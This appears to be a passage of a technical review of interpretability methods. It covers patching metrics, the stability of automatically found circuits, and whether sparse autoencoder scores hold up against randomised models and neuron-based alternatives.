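
### Probability or logit difference

The choice of output measure can also cause components to be missed. After token replacement, the probability of the original answer is only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant lowering the probability by at least 0.027. One of the negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, so it was not detected. The logit difference has no such limit, and with it they detected both negative heads.

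Logits also fit the model's arithmetic better than probabilities do, because components add their outputs together. A head can easily add 2 to a logit, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that this may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already added.

The logit difference can also mislead when a patch simply breaks the model. Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that leaves both names equally likely moves it from −3 to 0. This looks like 50% recovery, although the model's output no longer distinguishes the right name from the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of both names and computing several measures.

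### Restoring or removing

Patching works in two directions. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient by putting its clean activations into a corrupted run and seeing whether they restore the answer. Noising tests whether a component is necessary by putting its corrupted activations into a clean run and seeing whether they break the answer. Despite its name, noising doesn't have to involve random noise.

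Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on A and B:

| Circuit | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | no effect, B is still corrupted | output breaks |
| C needs either A or B | output restored | no effect, B is still clean |

Someone who used only one direction could miss A in one of the two circuits. The name movers and their backups resemble the "either" case, which is why removing the name movers does so little damage.

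Sufficiency can also be misleading when a component comes late in the network. For example, a model might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by having a head copy "Nobel" forward and a later neuron combine the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean activation alone would bring back "Prize", but only because that activation was computed using the head's output.

The two directions also test a whole circuit differently. Miller and colleagues point out that if researchers restore the circuit's activations in a corrupted run, the clean signal can leak out through connections outside the circuit. If they instead corrupt every edge outside the circuit in a clean run, the signal can only travel through the circuit, so this is the stricter test of whether the circuit is enough.

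### How much automatic circuits vary

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, too many to study by hand. A common shortcut, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output to estimate the effect of replacing that activation. This is close to gradient × input, applied inside the network. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs, as Integrated Gradients does. Software then keeps the edges with the highest scores.

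*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) uses the Jaccard index to measure how much the resulting circuits change. The index is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so it is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common.

Their most striking figures come from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a newer model than GPT-2. For each task, they used different settings to find seven circuits and compared each with the median circuit. The table's shared-edge counts follow from the circuits' sizes and the index.

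| Task | Edges in median circuit | Edges in other circuit | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a later year | 28 | 10 | 3 | 0.086 |
| Indirect object | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.071 |

These overlaps are very low, but the circuits are so small that a few edges can change the overlap a lot. On the indirect-object task, both circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. The result for years is harder to dismiss, because both circuits there differed from the full model on only about 20% of prompts.

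That comparison changed two settings at once, the replacement value and how scores were combined across prompts. When only the replacement value changed, the method found 16 edges, and the index of 0.571 implies that all of them were among the median circuit's 28. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from combining the scores with a median instead of a sum.

GPT-2 small was more stable. When Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the same set of indirect-object prompts, with repeats allowed, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.67. With newly generated prompts, the average was 0.88. For the task with years, they varied many settings and found 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Only a few edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The methods thus find circuits in roughly the same area of the network, but not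 the same exact circuit.

Some of this variation exists even without approximation. When the researchers measured exactly the effect of replacing each edge, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, which approximates that effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They recommend reporting how much a circuit changes over at least 100 random resamples, and tentatively suggest calling it stable only if its average index is at least 0.8. The indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small are below that minimum, at 0.67.

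### A more stable score

Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to a shortcut in EAP-IG. Write a_k for an activation at step k of K, and g_k for the gradient of the output with respect to it. The two scores are

EAP-IG: Σ g_k × (a_K − a_0) / K

CEAP: Σ g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

EAP-IG acts as if the activation changed by the same amount at every step. CEAP, a new method, uses the actual change. Suppose that an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in one step and from 0.9 to 1 in the next, while the gradient is 2 during the first step and 0 during the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1. CEAP gives 1.8, which is correct because the activation made 90% of its change while the output was responding to it.

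Wu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives a higher absolute score to the branch whose replacement changes the output more. EAP-IG can get this order wrong.

In tests on four models, the circuits CEAP found from different samples of prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as those EAP-IG found. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP didn't gain stability by picking edges that are always active but irrelevant.

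Rewording the prompt is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small for individual prompts on a task where the model must match a verb to a singular or plural noun. The prompts fell into two groups by template, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase the task in endless ways.

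Méloux and colleagues report an average index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, which looks much more reassuring. Their result probably differs because they average scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges. If the dataset mixes several templates, the average can be stable even when no single prompt uses the resulting circuit, which could combine mechanisms that never operate together.

### Circuits that serve every task

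A circuit could also be stable because it contains components that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and the indirect-object task. For each task, they collected the components that appeared in the circuits for at least half the prompts.

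| EAP-IG circuits | Heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs across the task (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent, but removing the circuit for another task did almost as much damage as removing the right one. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but changed from prompt to prompt. (The indirect-object task was an exception, because removing its neurons left accuracy unchanged.)

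The usual checks would not have revealed this. For most tasks, removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random control with the same number of heads and MLPs. That result shows that the circuit contains important parts, but not that they are important specifically for its task.

The overlap is mostly due to MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Since the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small consists only of attention heads, this finding doesn't directly show that those heads aren't specific to their task. But it gives more reason to consider the role of the MLPs, which were left intact when the 87% was measured.

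Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with a method based on layer-wise relevance propagation. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

### Unreliable circuits or different tasks

One reading of these results is that circuits are artefacts of the way researchers look for them. Méloux and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the methods don't identify a unique mechanism. Miller and colleagues offer a more favourable reading, in which the ablation helps define the task, so two researchers who use different replacement values can find different circuits and both be right.

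The compiled model is strong evidence for the favourable reading, because the disagreement there disappeared once the methods and the answer key used the same ablation. This reading also fits the case of pixels, where replacing them with zeros or with noise can give rankings that differ but are both correct.

But this defence covers only some of the choices. Researchers answer different questions about GPT-2 when they replace activations with zeros than when they replace them with means. The question stays the same if they estimate the same mean from seven prompts or seventy, draw another sample of prompts, or approximate an effect they could measure exactly. If the circuit changes for those reasons, the change is error, which can be reduced with better methods such as CEAP, larger samples and exact measurements.

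Other choices follow from the researchers' own description of the circuit. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit specified as edges at certain positions should be tested on those edges at those positions. The 2022 circuit did badly on this test, with a median score well above 100%. Because the test matches the circuit's description, the result can't be dismissed as the answer to a different question. It suggests that the description leaves out connections that weaken the model's answer.

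Evidence other than ablation scores also supports the main idea behind the circuit. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that isn't repeated, mentioning "Mary" a second time should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the end of the prompt, and the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The result supports the claim that GPT-2 small relies on detecting repeated names, but it can't show which 26 heads are responsible.

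## Sparse autoencoders compared with random features

Neurons and attention heads are units set by a network's design, and a single one may respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept given its own direction in the space of activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find those directions. But in two sets of experiments, some of the usual scores for SAEs stayed high even when the language model, or part of the SAE, was random.

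### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE reads one activation vector x, such as the 2,304 numbers that the model Gemma-2-2B holds for a token at one of its middle layers. The encoder turns x into a much longer list z of feature activations, most of which are zero. The decoder stores one direction per feature and adds up the active ones to get a reconstruction x̂:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

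Here f is the activation rule, which sets most values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for active features, so a higher λ gives a sparser z.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the SAE may use only one feature. If the dictionary contains just the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best reconstruction is (0, 4), with a squared error of 9. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) reduces the error to zero, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). A larger dictionary therefore makes reconstruction easier, whether or not the network treats the new direction as a unit. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature, but we would learn nothing from it.

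The main choices are:

- **Dictionary size.** SAEs often have 16 to 64 times as many features as x has numbers.
- **Number of active features.** Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs across a range from 20 to 200 per token.
- **Activation rule.** TopK keeps the k largest values for each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested within larger ones.
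- **Random seed.** The seed sets the starting weights, and it can decide which design looks best. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several scores, each seed picked a different variant as the winner.

### What the usual scores measure

Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average activation gives 0.

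A few enormous activations can dominate the share of variance that an SAE explains. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs for GPT-2 that explained 99.3% of the total variance but only 85.1% of the variance in what it calls content. One training setting produced SAEs with an average of 0.05 active features per token, so most tokens activated no features. These SAEs still explained 95.4% of the total variance, but none of the variance in content.

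Automated interpretability uses a language model to describe a feature based on texts that activate it. A second model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and the accuracy of its predictions is the score.

Sparse probing tests whether a few features capture a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment. The software picks the one or five features whose activations differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on them.

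The RAVEL test measures causal editing by replacing some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but keeps its answer for the language as French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5.

That floor makes some results look better than they are. In one series of SAEs from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the causal editing score stayed at 0.499 with ten times as much training data. An edit with no effect would score about the same, so the stable score is not evidence that the edits worked.

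### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the 2018 randomisation tests to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
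- a model with new random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding

Most of the SAEs used the TopK rule with 32 active features and a dictionary 64 times as large as the activation vector. For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 randomly chosen features and then used the descriptions to judge marked-up texts.

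For Pythia-6.9b, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the version with fresh noise scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models. In the smallest models, the randomised versions had clearly lower interpretability scores, so the scores seem to become less useful for telling trained models from randomised ones as model size grows.

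One plausible reason SAE features from a random network can score well is that the network still gives each token a fairly consistent activation. An SAE can then learn a feature that is active whenever the word is "cat". The description "the word cat" predicts that feature well and deserves its high score, but the score doesn't show that the network learned anything in training.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread across tokens using entropy, which Hedström and colleagues had applied to attribution maps. A feature that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in randomised models, which suggests that the randomised models' features mostly responded to single tokens.

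Entropy separates trained from random networks, but high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract. The version with fresh noise also had consistently high entropy, because its features were unrelated to particular tokens.

### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first built artificial activations with known true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the right dictionary size and number of active features.

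When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three SAE designs only 7–9%, but explained variance did not reveal this difference because it was about 71% for all four.

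The percentages are low partly because they count every feature equally. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The SAEs mostly found common features, so they captured a larger share of activations than of features. This is little help to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

The test may also be harder than the real problem in one respect, because random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in Gemma's 2,304 and so are harder to tell apart. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder still, because their features are correlated. TopK again did best in a second synthetic test with correlated features, but it had no such advantage on real activations, where controls with random parts came close to it as well.

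### Freezing part of the SAE

Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three random controls. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine when each feature is active, but can still learn each feature's threshold. A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

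The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. "Probing" is the accuracy with one feature, where chance is 0.5.

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Gemma-2-2B, soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Gemma-2-2B, frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
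| Gemma-2-2B, frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3-8B, fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Llama-3-8B, soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Llama-3-8B, frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Llama-3-8B, frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

According to the paper's abstract, the controls "match fully-trained SAEs", scoring 0.69 against the trained SAEs' 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which scores only 0.55 for editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.66 for probing. No single control in the Gemma rows matches the trained SAE on every measure.

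The paper's significance tests also show a larger difference than the word "match" suggests. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing, and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

On Llama, the causal-editing scores are close together partly because there is a floor near 0.5. One JumpReLU control with a frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and probing at chance. Its causal-editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained JumpReLU SAE. Because a working SAE scores only 0.042 higher than a broken one, the Llama results are weak evidence about which controls are good at editing.

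Automated interpretability and probing scores depend only on the feature activations, which come from the encoder. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn when each feature should be active, so good scores on these measures are less surprising. The soft-frozen control scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

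This comparison casts the most doubt on probing. A frozen encoder scored 0.638 on Gemma and 0.713 on Llama even though its features had random activation patterns. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some features in a dictionary of tens of thousands will match a concept by chance.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder gives the paper its most striking results, but it is much less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If r is the random start and u is any direction perpendicular to it, the decoder can learn

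d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

Up to 0.6 of each direction's unit length can therefore come from training. If u is a true feature, d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Several features can also represent u together. Adding five such directions with the same u but different random starts gives a similarity of about 0.86 with u, because the random parts mostly point in different directions.

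Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature lies within the allowed distance of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the control must work through "vanishingly small adjustments". The calculation rules out a single direction that closely matches the feature, but not one that has a similarity of 0.6 to it.

They also tried stricter limits on Gemma. The last row below shows the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. The second column is derived from the cosine.

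| Minimum cosine | Length free to learn | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | all | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress how little the editing score falls between 0.80 and 0.95. But the editing score and explained variance both fall much further when the decoder can't learn at all, so the small learned part seems to account for much of both. In probing, however, the fully frozen decoder beats all three soft-frozen ones.

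The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one in the abstract. High probing scores are weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right features, and an SAE can perform well at causal editing even when its decoder directions are far from the true ones. The experiments don't show that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

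### A p-value from randomised models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) turns such comparisons into a general test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately run many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

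The proposed test runs the whole explanation method on the real model and on B randomised ones. If T is the score, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random models with T at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B)

Suppose that researchers train SAEs on 99 random models and that 4 of them match or beat the SAE for the real model. Then

p = (1 + 4) / (1 + 99) = 0.05

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator includes the real model among the 100. If the real model were no different from the random ones, it would have at most a 5% chance of ranking this high. Leaving out the 1s would give 4/99, or about 0.04, which slightly overstates the evidence.

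With B random runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so three runs can't give less than 0.25, however large the difference. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one graphics processor, so 19 would take nine and a half days and 99 about 50 days. The test takes far less computing time for methods that don't need to train anything large.

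*The Dead Salmons* demonstrates the comparison with random networks using probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions.

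A low p-value shows that a score is unlikely to come from a random model, but not that the difference is large or that the score measures what researchers care about. If features for single words get high interpretability scores, a trained model could pass the significance test by having slightly tidier features for single words.

### Choosing a fair randomisation

A random model can be too easy to beat. Pure noise in place of the embeddings makes nearly any SAE look good, which is why Heap and colleagues used it only as a lower reference point. The right comparison depends on the claim:

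| What researchers randomise | What a better score for the real model suggests |
|---|---|
| all weights | training added something |
| all weights except the embeddings | later layers added something to the embeddings |
| nothing, but they use an earlier checkpoint | later training added something |
| the SAE's encoder or decoder | training that part of the SAE helped |
| the axes, by rotating the activations | the individual neurons matter, not only the space they span |

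Keeping the real embeddings in a random baseline can greatly change the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons* trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and they still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. Every layer seems to encode geography when compared with guessing, but only the last few clearly add to what the embeddings already contain when compared with random layers on top of real embeddings.

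The size of the weights also matters. In tests by Heap and colleagues, models with random weights matched in size to the trained weights behaved more like the trained model than the initial untrained model did. Researchers who used only the initial model for comparison could mistake an effect of larger weights for an effect of learned structure.

Rotating the activations is a good control for claims about individual neurons but would be a poor one for an SAE, because an SAE with its dictionary rotated in the same way could reconstruct the rotated activations equally well.

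### Scores that separate better

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how much each output feature of a computation changes when an input feature changes. These measurements form a table called the Jacobian, which is sparse when each output feature depends on only a few input features. The Jacobians of trained networks were always much sparser than those of networks with random weights, even with ordinary SAEs, and the gap was larger with SAEs trained to make the Jacobian sparse. Jacobian sparsity suits claims about computation better than a score based only on when a feature is active, but it can't confirm what any one feature means.

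Less noisy scores would also help. Chanin repeatedly scored one fixed SAE with different evaluation seeds. For ordinary probing with one feature, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder on Gemma was smaller, at 0.029, though averaging over three seeds reduces this noise. A newer version of probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, would test the frozen controls better because its threshold was only 0.004.

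Other scores have worse problems than noise. Two of them measure how cleanly deleting features removes a concept, and when researchers deleted 500 features, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained longer. Taken at face value, they would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin recommends using neither.

### Neurons instead of learned features

Some researchers now doubt that an SAE is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of confusing neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs.

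One example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of texts that activate it would look arbitrary to someone who hadn't watched it develop.

Using neurons means there is no dictionary size or SAE seed to choose, but it still requires judgement, because the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges both and calls the figure a rough pointer. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

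Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, their work for Anthropic, by looking at what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated concepts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

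*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would be active in a passage, compared with random text.

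That last figure is the same kind of score that random networks did well on in Heap and colleagues' tests, so it needs the same controls. Simulating neurons from their descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing them, which is a stronger result because it tests the neurons' effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a control, to check whether neurons are special or any direction would work as well.

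The finding that few neurons matter at once depends on how researchers count. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. Including it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Across 23 open models, larger models in the same family needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has one clear function, nobody can read through 286,000 of them to explain one token. An SAE with 160 active features gives a much shorter list, although it leaves part of the activation unexplained.

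Researchers can also compare the two on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.
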